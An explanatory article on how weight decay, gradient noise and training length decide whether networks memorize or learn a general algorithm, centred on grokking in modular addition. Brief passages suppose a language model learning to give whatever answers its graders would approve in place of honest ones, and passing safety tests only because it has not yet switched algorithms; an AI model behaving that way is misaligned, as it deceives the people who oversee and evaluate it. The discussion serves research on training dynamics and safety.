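# How regularization strength, noise and training length affect which internal algorithm a neural network ends up using

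## Competing solutions and the settings that may choose between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values step by step until the network gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. The examples rarely determine how the network will behave on new inputs, because many different sets of parameter values can fit them, and some of these sets compute their answers in quite different ways. Researchers in optimization theory, interpretability and AI safety therefore study which procedure a network ends up with, and whether developers can influence this through settings chosen before training, such as how strongly training penalizes large parameter values, how much randomness its steps contain, and how long it runs.

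### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the standard small example. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses 113 instead of 12. Its network takes two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must return the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or neighbours, so the task is like completing a partly filled table. About 8,900 cells are empty and each could hold any of 113 answers, so about 113^8,900 different tables fit the training data, and only one of them is addition.

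A network can fit the training pairs by memorizing them, in effect as a lookup table with one entry per pair. It then answers correctly on every training pair and does no better than guessing on the others. "Lookup table" describes the network's behaviour more than its internal mechanism, since Nanda and colleagues analyzed the mechanism of the procedure that generalizes but not of the one that memorizes.

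The procedure that generalizes, the Fourier algorithm, represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

1. The first layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise, with w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency: how often the angle goes round the circle as a runs through its 113 values.
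2. The middle layers combine these with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the last layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly where c is the correct remainder.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies.

The last step is necessary because a single frequency separates right answers from wrong ones too weakly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores puts it far below the correct answer. The main network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies out of 56. When they deleted any one of the five from its output, the loss (the measure of error in training) rose considerably. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.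 These results are strong evidence that the network computes its answers this way.

### Algorithm, circuit and mixture

A *solution* is any set of parameter values that fits the training data well. Its *algorithm* is the procedure it uses to compute its answers, and a *circuit* is the part of the network that carries out an algorithm. Many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23 and found that each neuron came to use one frequency and that together the neurons used all eleven available. This is again the Fourier algorithm, but the circuit is quite different from one that uses five frequencies out of 56. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed the circuit on purpose. After ordinary training,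 the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer did the computation. A modified training rule, which gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, raised this to about 254. Both networks computed the sum by the same periodic method, at 99.8% and 97.6% test accuracy.

How finely to divide algorithms is partly a choice. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that add by a different geometric method from the one above, often with several imperfect copies of it side by side. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both methods as low-level variants of one abstract procedure. For most purposes, the distinction that matters is between memorizing and generalizing, because it determines how the network handles new inputs.

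Several circuits can also be active at once. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a network's output as w_G times the generalizing circuit's scores plus w_M times the memorizing circuit's scores. The two circuits agree on training pairs, so we can infer almost nothing about their proportions from the training data. On new pairs they disagree, and the larger contribution determines the answer. This is a simplified model, but real networks can show something similar. One network that Varma and colleagues trained on modular addition ended at 83% test accuracy, well above chance but well short of perfect. Such outcomes were rare (at least 6 of 200 runs), and they suspect that many of these networks would have generalized fully with more training. A mixture at the end of a run may therefore be stable, or it may be a slow transition between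 circuits that was unfinished when training stopped.

### The settings

Training changes a network's parameters to lower the *loss*, which for tasks of this kind is usually the cross-entropy. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.73. As Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, a network can get every training example right at any loss between zero and that figure, because the correct answer only has to have the highest probability. Once every answer is right, more confidence still lowers the loss, so training keeps changing the parameters and one algorithm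 can replace another.

The *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Plain gradient descent multiplies it by the *learning rate* η and subtracts the result from the parameters. Most training estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, whose size is the *batch size* B; this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each sample gives a slightly different estimate, and the resulting random variation in the updates is *gradient noise*. It shrinks as batches grow and vanishes when every update uses all the data. Nanda and colleagues used all the data in every update, so sampling noise cannot explain which algorithm their networks ended up using. The *training length* T is the number of updates. An *epoch* is one pass through the training data, which takes a single update with full batches.

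The *parameter norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and it measures their overall size. *Weight decay* pushes the norm down by shrinking every parameter by a small proportion at each training step, and λ controls its strength. A parameter keeps its size only if the gradient updates keep offsetting this shrinkage.

Many of the experiments use an optimizer called AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. In the form now common, its update is

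θ ← θ − η · ( m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λθ )

Here θ stands for the parameters, m̂ for a running average of recent gradients, v̂ for a running average of their squares, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ lets parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds, but the decay term λθ stands outside the fraction. The effect of a given λ depends on whether the formula multiplies the decay by the learning rate. With Nanda and colleagues' values, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the decay removes one thousandth of every parameter at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter did not multiply the decay by the learning rate, so in their notation λ = 1 would erase the old parameters in a single step.

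An older method, the L2 penalty, adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm. The penalty's gradient is λθ, so the plain SGD update becomes θ − η(g + λθ), where g is the gradient of the original loss. This is the same as weight decay, and many people use the two names interchangeably. Under Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, the two methods differ. The penalty's gradient enters the running averages together with the loss gradient, and the division by √v̂ rescales both. If two parameters have the same value but one typically has gradients a hundred times larger, the L2 penalty shrinks the one with larger gradients roughly a hundred times more weakly, whereas decoupled weight decay shrinks both at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that for adaptive optimizers of this type, no choice of penalty strength makes the two methods equivalent.

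This still causes confusion when comparing experiments. Sager and colleagues' reference strength of 0.001 is for the coupled version, so it is not on the same scale as the 0.1 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as a typical decoupled value for large language models.

### Grokking

Interest in the competition between memorizing and generalizing grew out of an unexpected result in *Grokking* (2022). Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to complete tables of arithmetic and other operations. In their best-known run, they trained the network on half the table for division modulo 97. It fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 steps and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They named this late generalization *grokking*.

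Later accounts often tie grokking to weight decay, with some reason. Power and colleagues found that weight decay improved generalization more than anything else they tried, and they used it at λ = 1 in most of their experiments. But they left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalization can begin.

Nanda and colleagues then measured how much of the training performance depended on the five Fourier frequencies, and how well the network would do with those frequencies alone. In the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized the training pairs and made no use of the frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the Fourier circuit formed and the network gradually came to rely on it for the training pairs, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test performance jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the remains of the memorizing circuit disappeared.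 The sudden improvement on the test set therefore came at the end of a gradual internal change. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan have since shown the same kind of hidden change under tighter control. In 20 runs on addition modulo 31, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%.

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or some other regularization (any measure that restrains a network during training) did not generalize on this task at all, and the Fourier circuit did not seem to form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. The natural interpretation at the time was that regularization determines which solution a network ends up using.

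Later work has weakened that reading. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the failure to the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Once the correct logit is far enough ahead, the other terms in the softmax sum are rounded away, the loss becomes exactly zero, and the correct answers no longer contribute to the gradient. Learning then stops, sometimes before the network has made any progress toward a general algorithm. With a substitute for softmax that avoids this problem, networks generalized on the common grokking tasks without regularization, while their parameter norm grew. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the standard calculation instead. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, test accuracy with the usual code rose to 61%, then fell to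 23% when the network reached the precision limit. With the corrected code, it rose to 85%. Nanda and colleagues had already used higher precision for this calculation, but that only delays reaching the limit. Their result holds for the networks, arithmetic and training length they used, but it does not establish that modular addition requires regularization.

### What a setting can do

Suppose two training runs differ in one setting, such as λ. The setting may change which algorithm the network ends up using, so that one run ends with the lookup table and the other with the Fourier algorithm, and more training would not bring them together. Where circuits share the output, a lasting shift in their proportions also counts as this kind of change. Alternatively, the setting may change only how long the network takes to reach the same algorithm. If one run reaches it at epoch 10,000 and the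 other at epoch 1,000,000, they look different only if training stops between those epochs. Or the setting may do neither, because something else, such as the amount of data, already determines both the outcome and the pace.

A single run of fixed length cannot distinguish the first two cases. A network that still memorizes at epoch 40,000 may do so permanently or may generalize later, and the history of grokking without weight decay shows how easily the two are confused. A longer run can distinguish them only if nothing unrelated, such as a rounding error, has stopped training in the meantime.

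Which algorithm a network learns matters little for modular addition, but it matters more when the competing algorithms differ in safety. A language model trained on examples of honest answers might fit them by answering honestly, or by giving whatever answer its graders are likely to approve. If the graders made no mistakes on those examples, both algorithms fit equally well, and they give different answers only later, when the honest answer differs from the one graders would approve. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour, raises a similar question about which of several possible generalizations training produces.

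A developer who knew that weight decay affected which algorithm a network ends up using could look for a strength that produces the safe one, and could expect the network to keep using it if training continued under the same conditions. But the algorithm that weight decay favours need not be the safe one. In modular addition, it happens to be the general rule that people want. Weight decay favours efficient circuits, which produce larger outputs for a given parameter norm, and this efficiency has no built-in connection with honesty or harmlessness.

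If weight decay changed only how long a network takes to switch algorithms, safety would depend on when training stopped. A model could pass its tests because it had not yet switched to the unsafe algorithm, and a longer run with the same settings could reverse the result. A model that looks unsafe might also just need more training steps, which could then have the same effect as stronger decay. If weight decay affected neither the timing nor the final algorithm, tuning it would waste effort and perhaps create false confidence. The developer would do better to change the data so that the two algorithms no longer fit it equally well.

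## What a weight penalty favours and how fast it acts

Weight decay affects both which solution has the lowest combined loss and penalty and how quickly a network moves toward it. The ranking of solutions compares finished networks, so it doesn't involve time, whereas the speed depends on the path a network takes through training.

### The solution with the lowest total

Plain gradient descent with weight decay moves downhill on the sum L + λΩ. Here L is the training loss and Ω is a measure of complexity, which for weight decay is half the squared parameter norm. (With AdamW this is only approximately true.)

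Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, compared three kinds of solution. A memorizing solution fits the training data best but needs the largest parameters. A generalizing solution fits equally well or slightly worse, with smaller parameters. A collapsed solution has shrunk so far that it no longer fits the data at all. If ℓ stands for the loss of each and ω for its complexity, then ℓ_M ≤ ℓ_G < ℓ_C and ω_C < ω_G < ω_M. As λ grows, each total rises along a straight line whose slope is the complexity, and the lines cross at two strengths:

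λ_MG = (ℓ_G − ℓ_M) / (ω_M − ω_G)

λ_GC = (ℓ_C − ℓ_G) / (ω_G − ω_C)

If λ_MG is smaller than λ_GC, the memorizing solution has the lowest total at penalty strengths below λ_MG, the generalizing solution has it between λ_MG and λ_GC, and the collapsed solution has it above λ_GC.

Suppose the losses are 0.001, 0.011 and 4.57 and the complexities are 1000, 200 and 0. The third loss, 4.57, is log 97, the loss of a network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers. The lower crossing is then 0.010/800 = 0.0000125, and the upper crossing is 4.559/200, or about 0.023.

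| λ | Memorizing total | Generalizing total | Collapsed total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 4.57 | memorizing |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.211 | 4.57 | generalizing |
| 0.03 | 30.001 | 6.011 | 4.57 | collapsed |

The middle range exists only if the generalizing solution is simple enough to make up for its worse fit. If its complexity were 998 instead of 200, the crossings would be at 0.005 and 0.0046, in the wrong order, so the generalizing solution would not have the lowest total at any strength.

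Stronger decay is also not always better, because a strong enough penalty outweighs any difference in loss. Verma gives a general bound on λ. If the loss cannot exceed L_max, the best solution at any λ above L_max/ε lies within ε of the lowest possible complexity. This is because moving to the simplest solution from one further away than ε raises the loss by at most L_max but lowers the penalty by more than L_max. In the example, with L_max = 4.57 and ε = 200, the bound is again about 0.023.

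The theorem treats the loss and complexity of each solution as fixed, and Verma does not use it to predict the threshold in real training runs. A real network can trade loss against complexity by scaling its logits up or down. Which algorithm a penalty favours therefore depends on how much parameter norm each one needs to produce logits of a given size.

### Circuit efficiency

This is the starting point of Varma and colleagues (no relation to Verma's paper). The cross-entropy rewards larger logits even after the network gets every training example right, while weight decay holds back the parameters that produce them, and training settles where the two pressures balance. An efficient circuit gains more from the first pressure and loses less to the second. On this view, grokking needs three ingredients:

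1. There is a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit. Both fit the training data, and only the generalizing one works on new inputs.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

The network then memorizes first. As the generalizing circuit forms, training can keep the logits large and still lower the weight norm by strengthening this circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

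Varma and colleagues showed in a small simulation that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. They replaced both circuits with lookup tables and trained only the weights w_G and w_M that multiply the tables' outputs. Each weight was the product of two numbers, so the gradient for one number was proportional to the other, and a small starting value made learning slow. The starting values were 0.005 for the generalizing circuit and 1 for the memorizing one. At full strength, the generalizing circuit needed a norm of 1 and the memorizing circuit a norm of 2. w_G began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then largely replaced w_M. When they raised the generalizing circuit's norm to 4, the test loss stayed high throughout. When they instead gave both circuits the same starting values, the test loss fell together with the training loss, without the delay.

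In this simulation, the starting values affect only the speed, and the norms determine which combination of weights has the lowest total. Real networks do not have such separate controls, and the simulation cannot show whether they meet the three conditions.

Varma and colleagues argue that whether a generalizing circuit is more efficient than a memorizing one depends on the amount of training data. A circuit that already generalizes gets a new example right without any change, but a memorizing circuit has to store it, which takes more norm for the same logits. With only a handful of examples, memorizing needs little norm and is probably more efficient. The norm it needs rises with every example, while the norm needed for the general rule stays the same, so at some point the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size, and weight decay favours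 memorization below it and generalization above it.

They tested the premise on addition modulo 113. They trained on random labels to get networks that could only memorize, and on large datasets to get networks that only generalized. In the generalizing networks, they checked that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the Fourier pattern. For logits of a given size, the weight norm rose with the amount of data in the memorizing networks but not in the generalizing ones. However, the results varied a good deal between random starting points, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

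The critical dataset size is therefore not a single sharp number. Some networks that started from random parameters reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that started from a generalizing solution ended at a similar accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the concept of a critical dataset size is oversimplified, because the starting point and course of training influence which circuits a network finds.

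In the theory, the critical dataset size depends on the norms that the two circuits need to produce the same logits. The penalty strength λ multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor, so changing it doesn't change which penalty is larger. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would be the same for every positive λ, and tested this by retraining generalizing networks on less data. They expected that λ could still change how long a network takes to generalize.

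### One circuit or a mixture

The more efficient circuit may take over completely or only get the larger share. Varma and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how a circuit's weight penalty grows with its output.

Assume both circuits give identical logits on the training data, so the loss depends only on w_G + w_M. In a network with κ layers, no constant terms and ReLU units (which set negative values to zero), multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit that needs norm P at weight 1 therefore needs norm w^(1/κ)·P at weight w, and its penalty is proportional to w^(2/κ)·P².

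If κ is below 2, this penalty grows faster than the weight. A small contribution from any circuit then adds almost no penalty, so the total is lowest for a mixture of circuits, with each weight proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is 2 or more, the total is lowest when the most efficient circuit produces all the output. Above 2, this is because the penalty grows more slowly than the weight, so extra output adds the least penalty when it comes from the circuit that is already large.

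If the generalizing circuit has norm 1, the memorizing circuit has norm 2, and their weights sum to 1, then putting all the weight on the generalizing circuit gives a penalty of 1 for any κ. Moving 20% of the weight to the memorizing circuit lowers the penalty to 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 when κ = 1, but raises it to about 0.86 + 1.37 = 2.23 when κ = 3. The simulation described above used κ = 1.2, for which the penalty is lowest when the generalizing circuit has 8 times the weight of the memorizing one.

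λ does not appear in the condition on κ or in the formula for the proportions. It determines how large the total weight is, and if it is strong enough it can push that total to zero, but it does not change how the circuits divide it. In this model, then, changing λ within the range where the network still fits its data neither changes the winner nor shifts the mixture.

Varma and colleagues leave open which case applies to real networks. The network that ended at 83% test accuracy suggests coexistence. So does the ratio of the generalizing to the memorizing contribution, which changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude across networks trained on different amounts of data. However, they measured this ratio indirectly, with a method that tends to overstate the generalizing circuit's contribution.

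When κ is above 2 and one circuit takes over completely, the penalty rises infinitely steeply at w = 0, so adding a tiny amount of a new circuit raises the total loss, penalty included. A network that only memorizes is then at a local minimum, even though a generalizing network would have a lower total loss. Gradient descent may therefore not find the arrangement that the theorem identifies as best. A generalizing circuit would have to start some other way. For instance, part of it could form before the network finishes memorizing, or gradient noise could move the network out of that minimum. For circuits of similar efficiency, Varma and colleagues consider it possible that the random starting point determines which one wins, or that the memorizing circuit always wins because the network learns it first.

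### When λ can change the ranking

Verma's theorem and the circuit-efficiency theory seem to disagree about whether the size of λ matters. In the theorem, memorizing wins when λ is below the lower crossing, while in the circuit-efficiency theory any positive λ ranks the two solutions the same way. The difference comes from the numerator of the lower crossing, ℓ_G − ℓ_M. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, the numerator is zero and so is the crossing. Every positive λ up to the point of collapse then favours the generalizing solution, as Varma and colleagues predict for datasets above the critical size.

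The two solutions in the worked example differ in loss by 0.010, but with cross-entropy such a gap may only mean that one network has smaller logits. If all the wrong answers share the same logit, the right answer's logit is 9.07 higher at a loss of 0.011 and 11.47 higher at a loss of 0.001. Scaling up the generalizing circuit's logits by about 26% closes the gap and raises the circuit's complexity from 200 to about 253 if κ is 2, or to about 320 if κ is 1. In both cases it then fits as well as the memorizing solution with less than a third of the complexity, so the lower crossing disappears.

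A crossing above zero remains when no rescaling can make the general rule fit the training data as well as a lookup table does, as happens when some labels are wrong. If 1% of the training labels in addition modulo 97 are random errors, a lookup table can store them, but a network that applies the rule can at best put 99% of its probability on the correct sum, which leaves a loss of about 0.10. With the complexities of the example, the lower crossing is then about 0.00013, and a penalty weaker than that favours a network that reproduces the errors.

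In the example of honest and approval-seeking answers, if graders occasionally reward a false answer, an algorithm that predicts their judgements fits the data better than honesty does. Strong enough weight decay could still favour honesty, but only if honesty needed a smaller weight norm than predicting the graders.

### Drift along the fitted solutions

A ranking cannot tell us when training reaches the favoured solution, or whether it does. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, analyzed gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps become very small:

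dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here w stands for the parameters, F for the loss and ∇F for its gradient. When λ is small, the parameters at first follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay and quickly reach a solution. In a network with many more parameters than it needs, the solutions form a continuous set, along which the parameters can change while the fit stays the same. The loss gradient is zero on this set, so only the weak pull of weight decay still moves the parameters. If it pulls them off the set, the loss gradient pushes them back. The parameters therefore drift along the set in the direction that lowers their norm fastest, over a time of order 1/λ.

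*The Geometry of Grokking* (Muşat, 2025) gives another proof of this behaviour and a very small example. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Training starts at (−1, 1). The loss gradient is the same for both weights, so it raises them equally, and the model arrives near (0, 2). At this point its output is twice the second number, so it gives 10 for 3 + 5. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so weight decay slowly removes the difference between them. The squared norm falls from 4 to 2 as the model moves to near (1, 1), which is addition. Muşat ran this with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. With smaller values, the model stayed closer to a perfect fit and took longer to learn addition.

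The two papers write the weight penalty differently, which affects comparisons between their rates. Boursier and colleagues use (λ/2)‖w‖², under which the difference between the two weights shrinks as e^(−λt). Muşat uses λ‖θ‖², which doubles the rate for the same λ.

Boursier and colleagues also tested the idea on a larger problem. They generated a 20-by-20 table of numbers from three underlying patterns, showed the model half of the entries, and trained it to fill in the rest. The model soon fitted the visible entries by combining many patterns, but it got the hidden entries wrong. Much later, under a weight decay of 0.001, all but three of the patterns had faded and the model recovered the full table.

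Their theorem shows that if we measure time in units of 1/λ, runs with smaller and smaller λ approach the same path along the set of solutions. Reducing an already small λ therefore slows the network's drift along the path without changing the path itself. This is the best theoretical reason to think that λ, when small, affects how long the network takes to reach an algorithm rather than which algorithm it reaches. At λ = 0 there is no drift, so training forever with very weak decay and training forever with none can lead to different solutions. Strong decay can also change the initial fitting, and therefore where the drift begins.

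The drift may not reach the solution with the lowest norm, because it stops wherever no small move along the set lowers the norm further. If the memorizing solution is such a point, the network stays there even if another solution has a lower norm.

A lower norm also doesn't guarantee better generalization. In Muşat's example, the training data fit "double the second number" just as well as "add the numbers". If doubling had been the intended rule, weight decay would have moved the network away from a correct solution. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) shows that penalties favouring other properties, such as having few non-zero weights, can also produce delayed generalization when a solution with that property generalizes.

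The theorem covers regression, where the network predicts numbers and can reach zero loss with finite parameters. It does not cover classification tasks in which the network gets every training example right. In those tasks, no finite parameters give exactly zero loss, so there is no set of perfect solutions to drift along, and without weight decay the parameters would grow forever. Most grokking experiments are of this kind. Their networks often behave as if the theorem applied, but nobody has proved it for them in this form.

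### How long the switch takes

A simple calculation turns the 1/λ timescale into a number of training steps. Let V be the squared parameter norm, V_mem its value when the network has just memorized the training data, and V_post its value when the network generalizes. If weight decay is the only thing that changes the norm, each step multiplies every parameter by (1 − ηλ) and therefore multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)². For small ηλ this is very nearly e^(−2ηλ), so after t steps

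V = V_mem · e^(−2ηλt)

Setting V equal to V_post and solving for t gives the delay:

t = ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a law of this form, up to a constant factor. The natural unit of time is the weight-decay time, 1/(ηλ), the number of steps over which decay alone shrinks a parameter by a factor of about 2.7. In the example with complexities of 1000 and 200, V has to fall by a factor of 5, which takes 0.80 weight-decay times, or about 80,500 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01.

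The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The network memorizes before it generalizes. Under very strong decay, its parameters may shrink before it has fitted anything.
- The loss gradient does not affect the norm. In the drift that Boursier and colleagues describe, it cancels part of the pull, so the norm falls more slowly and the formula gives a minimum. In Muşat's example, with the penalty written as (λ/2)‖w‖², the squared norm takes a time of 1.15/λ to fall from 4 to 2.2, nearly four times the 0.30/λ from the formula. In the AdamW runs that Truong and colleagues examined, V approached its final value at a rate of about 0.0014 per step, where pure shrinkage would give 0.002.
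- The network generalizes when its norm reaches V_post. Shrinking all the parameters together would only make the logits smaller. To change its algorithm, the network needs a route from the memorizing to the generalizing solution along which it keeps fitting the data.
- V_mem and V_post are the same for every λ. In fact, weaker decay lets both grow. When Truong and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.1, V_mem rose from about 2,600 to 13,400 and V_post from about 270 to 1,900. Their ratio changed much less, from about 10 to 7, and only its logarithm enters the formula, so the delay should still be roughly proportional to 1/λ.
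- Gradient noise is small. Noise adds to the squared norm at every step and keeps it above a floor proportional to η/λ. If the floor is higher than V_post, the norm never gets there.

### Why a fixed run length creates a threshold

Researchers usually train all their networks for the same number of steps T and record which ones generalize. If memorizing takes up only a small part of the run, a network succeeds when its delay is shorter than T. Solving the delay formula for λ gives the weakest decay that is fast enough:

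λ_T = ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηT)

Below this strength, the run ends before the network switches to the generalizing solution. Experiments with runs of that length therefore show a critical weight decay, even if the generalizing solution has the lower total loss at every positive λ. The threshold can look quite sharp, although the ranking of the solutions does not change there.

The running example shows how far apart the two kinds of threshold can be. With η = 0.001 and a fivefold fall in V, the apparent critical value depends on the run as follows:

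| Run length T (steps) | Apparent critical λ |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.040 |
| 100,000 | 0.0080 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00080 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000080 |

Even the longest of these runs gives a threshold more than six times the lower crossing of 0.0000125, where the ranking would change. A network trained at that crossing would need about 64 million steps to switch. For a run of 20,000 steps, the threshold lies above the upper crossing of 0.023, where the collapsed solution takes over. No strength would then be both high enough to act in time and low enough to avoid collapse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network cannot learn the rule.

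Verma made a similar calculation for real networks that learned addition modulo 97, using the share of the total fall in the norm that must be complete by the end of the run instead of a ratio of norms. With a share of 99%, a run length of 20,000 and a fitted speed-up factor of 18.6, the calculation gives a threshold of 0.0124, which is within the uncertainty of the measured one. This support is weakened by its dependence on the chosen share, since 90% would give 0.0062, well outside that range. The speed-up factor is also uncertain, because it comes from a fit to a single run, and fits to the early part of five runs ranged from 8.1 to 19.2. Verma attributes the factor to AdamW, but most of it probably comes from the difference between epochs and updates. The run length appears to be in epochs, and with about 4,700 training pairs in batches of 512, each epoch contains nine or ten updates.

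A better test is to change the length of the run. If the threshold comes from the delay, doubling either the training time T or the learning rate η should roughly halve the critical weight decay. If the threshold comes from a change in the ranking, it should not move, because neither T nor η appears in the formula for the crossing.

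## How gradient noise can move a network between solutions

If a memorizing network is at a local minimum of the penalized loss, weight decay cannot move it away, but gradient noise might. Batch size would then matter as well as λ, and the network could take far longer to switch than the 1/(ηλ) steps needed when weight decay drives the switch.

### Gradient noise as heat

A gradient computed from B examples equals the true gradient plus a random error whose variance is proportional to 1/B. Over k steps with learning rate η, a true gradient that hardly changes moves the parameters a distance proportional to kη. The errors partly cancel, and the movement they cause has a variance proportional to kη²/B. The noise variance per unit of distance moved downhill is therefore proportional to η/B. Doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps needed to go the same distance downhill but quadruples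 the noise variance of each step, so the total noise variance doubles.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write this as an equation for small learning rates:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(η/B) · C^(1/2) dW

Here t is the number of steps times η, C describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and dW is pure random motion. A particle in a warm liquid follows an equation of the same form, because a force pulls it downhill while collisions with molecules knock it about. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, the match is exact, and the effective temperature is

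T_eff = ησ² / (2B)

A learning rate of 0.1 with batches of 100 therefore gives the same temperature as 0.2 with batches of 200.

### Waiting to cross a barrier

Let U be the penalized loss, L + λΩ, and suppose that every path from the memorizing to the generalizing solution rises by at least ΔU. To get across, the network needs a run of errors that happen to push it uphill. The chance of such a run falls exponentially with the height of the barrier, so the average wait is

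t_esc ≈ t₀ · e^(ΔU/T_eff)

This is the Arrhenius law, which chemists use for reaction rates. The factor t₀ depends on the shape of the landscape and, counted in steps, is proportional to 1/η. With a barrier of 0.5, the exponential is about 150 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 22,000 at 0.05. Doubling the batch size, which halves the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05, would therefore make the wait about 150 times longer, whereas the weight-decay time does not depend on the batch size.

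### The odds after a very long run

If training continues long enough, the network crosses the barrier many times in both directions, and the share of time it spends at each solution settles down. For the idealized equation, the probability density at parameters θ is proportional to e^(−U(θ)/T_eff). If U is roughly constant at U_G over the generalizing region, which has volume V_G, the probability of being there is proportional to V_G · e^(−U_G/T_eff). The same holds for the memorizing region, and dividing one by the other gives the odds:

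P_G / P_M = (V_G / V_M) · e^((U_M − U_G)/T_eff)

The odds don't depend on the height of the barrier, because a higher barrier slows crossings in both directions by the same factor. The height does affect how long it takes for the odds to apply.

In the earlier example, the memorizing solution has a loss of 0.001 and a complexity of 1000, and the generalizing solution has a loss of 0.011 and a complexity of 200. Suppose that the memorizing region has 10,000 times the volume of the generalizing region.

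| λ | T_eff | (U_M − U_G)/T_eff | ln(V_G/V_M) | Generalizing : memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.79 | −9.21 | 1 : 4,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 7.9 | −9.21 | 1 : 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 15.8 | −9.21 | 730 : 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 15.9 | −9.21 | 800 : 1 |

The generalizing solution has the lower penalized loss in every row, but it is the more likely outcome only in the last two. With noise, the size of λ therefore matters in a way that it doesn't in the circuit-efficiency theory. Even if both solutions fit equally well, they are equally likely only at λ = T_eff · ln(V_M/V_G)/(ω_M − ω_G), which is about 0.0012 at a temperature of 0.1. This threshold doesn't change with longer training, but it does change with η/B. Varying the training length is therefore a more reliable way to identify a threshold caused by delay than varying the learning rate.

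Volume ratios in real networks could be far larger than 10,000. If one region is just 1% wider than the other in each of 100,000 directions, the logarithm of the ratio is about 995. At a temperature of 0.1, this difference in volume outweighs any difference in penalized loss below 99.5.

Researchers disagree about which region is larger. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) discusses the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize because good solutions occupy more of parameter space. In earlier work supporting this hypothesis, researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, argue the opposite for modular addition. They say the Fourier algorithm needs precisely tuned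 parameters, while a lookup table tolerates small changes. For addition modulo 41, the curvature they measured at the generalizing solution was 721 times higher than their optimizer could initially have tolerated. But they measured curvature in the steepest direction, and volume depends on every direction, so both views could be right.

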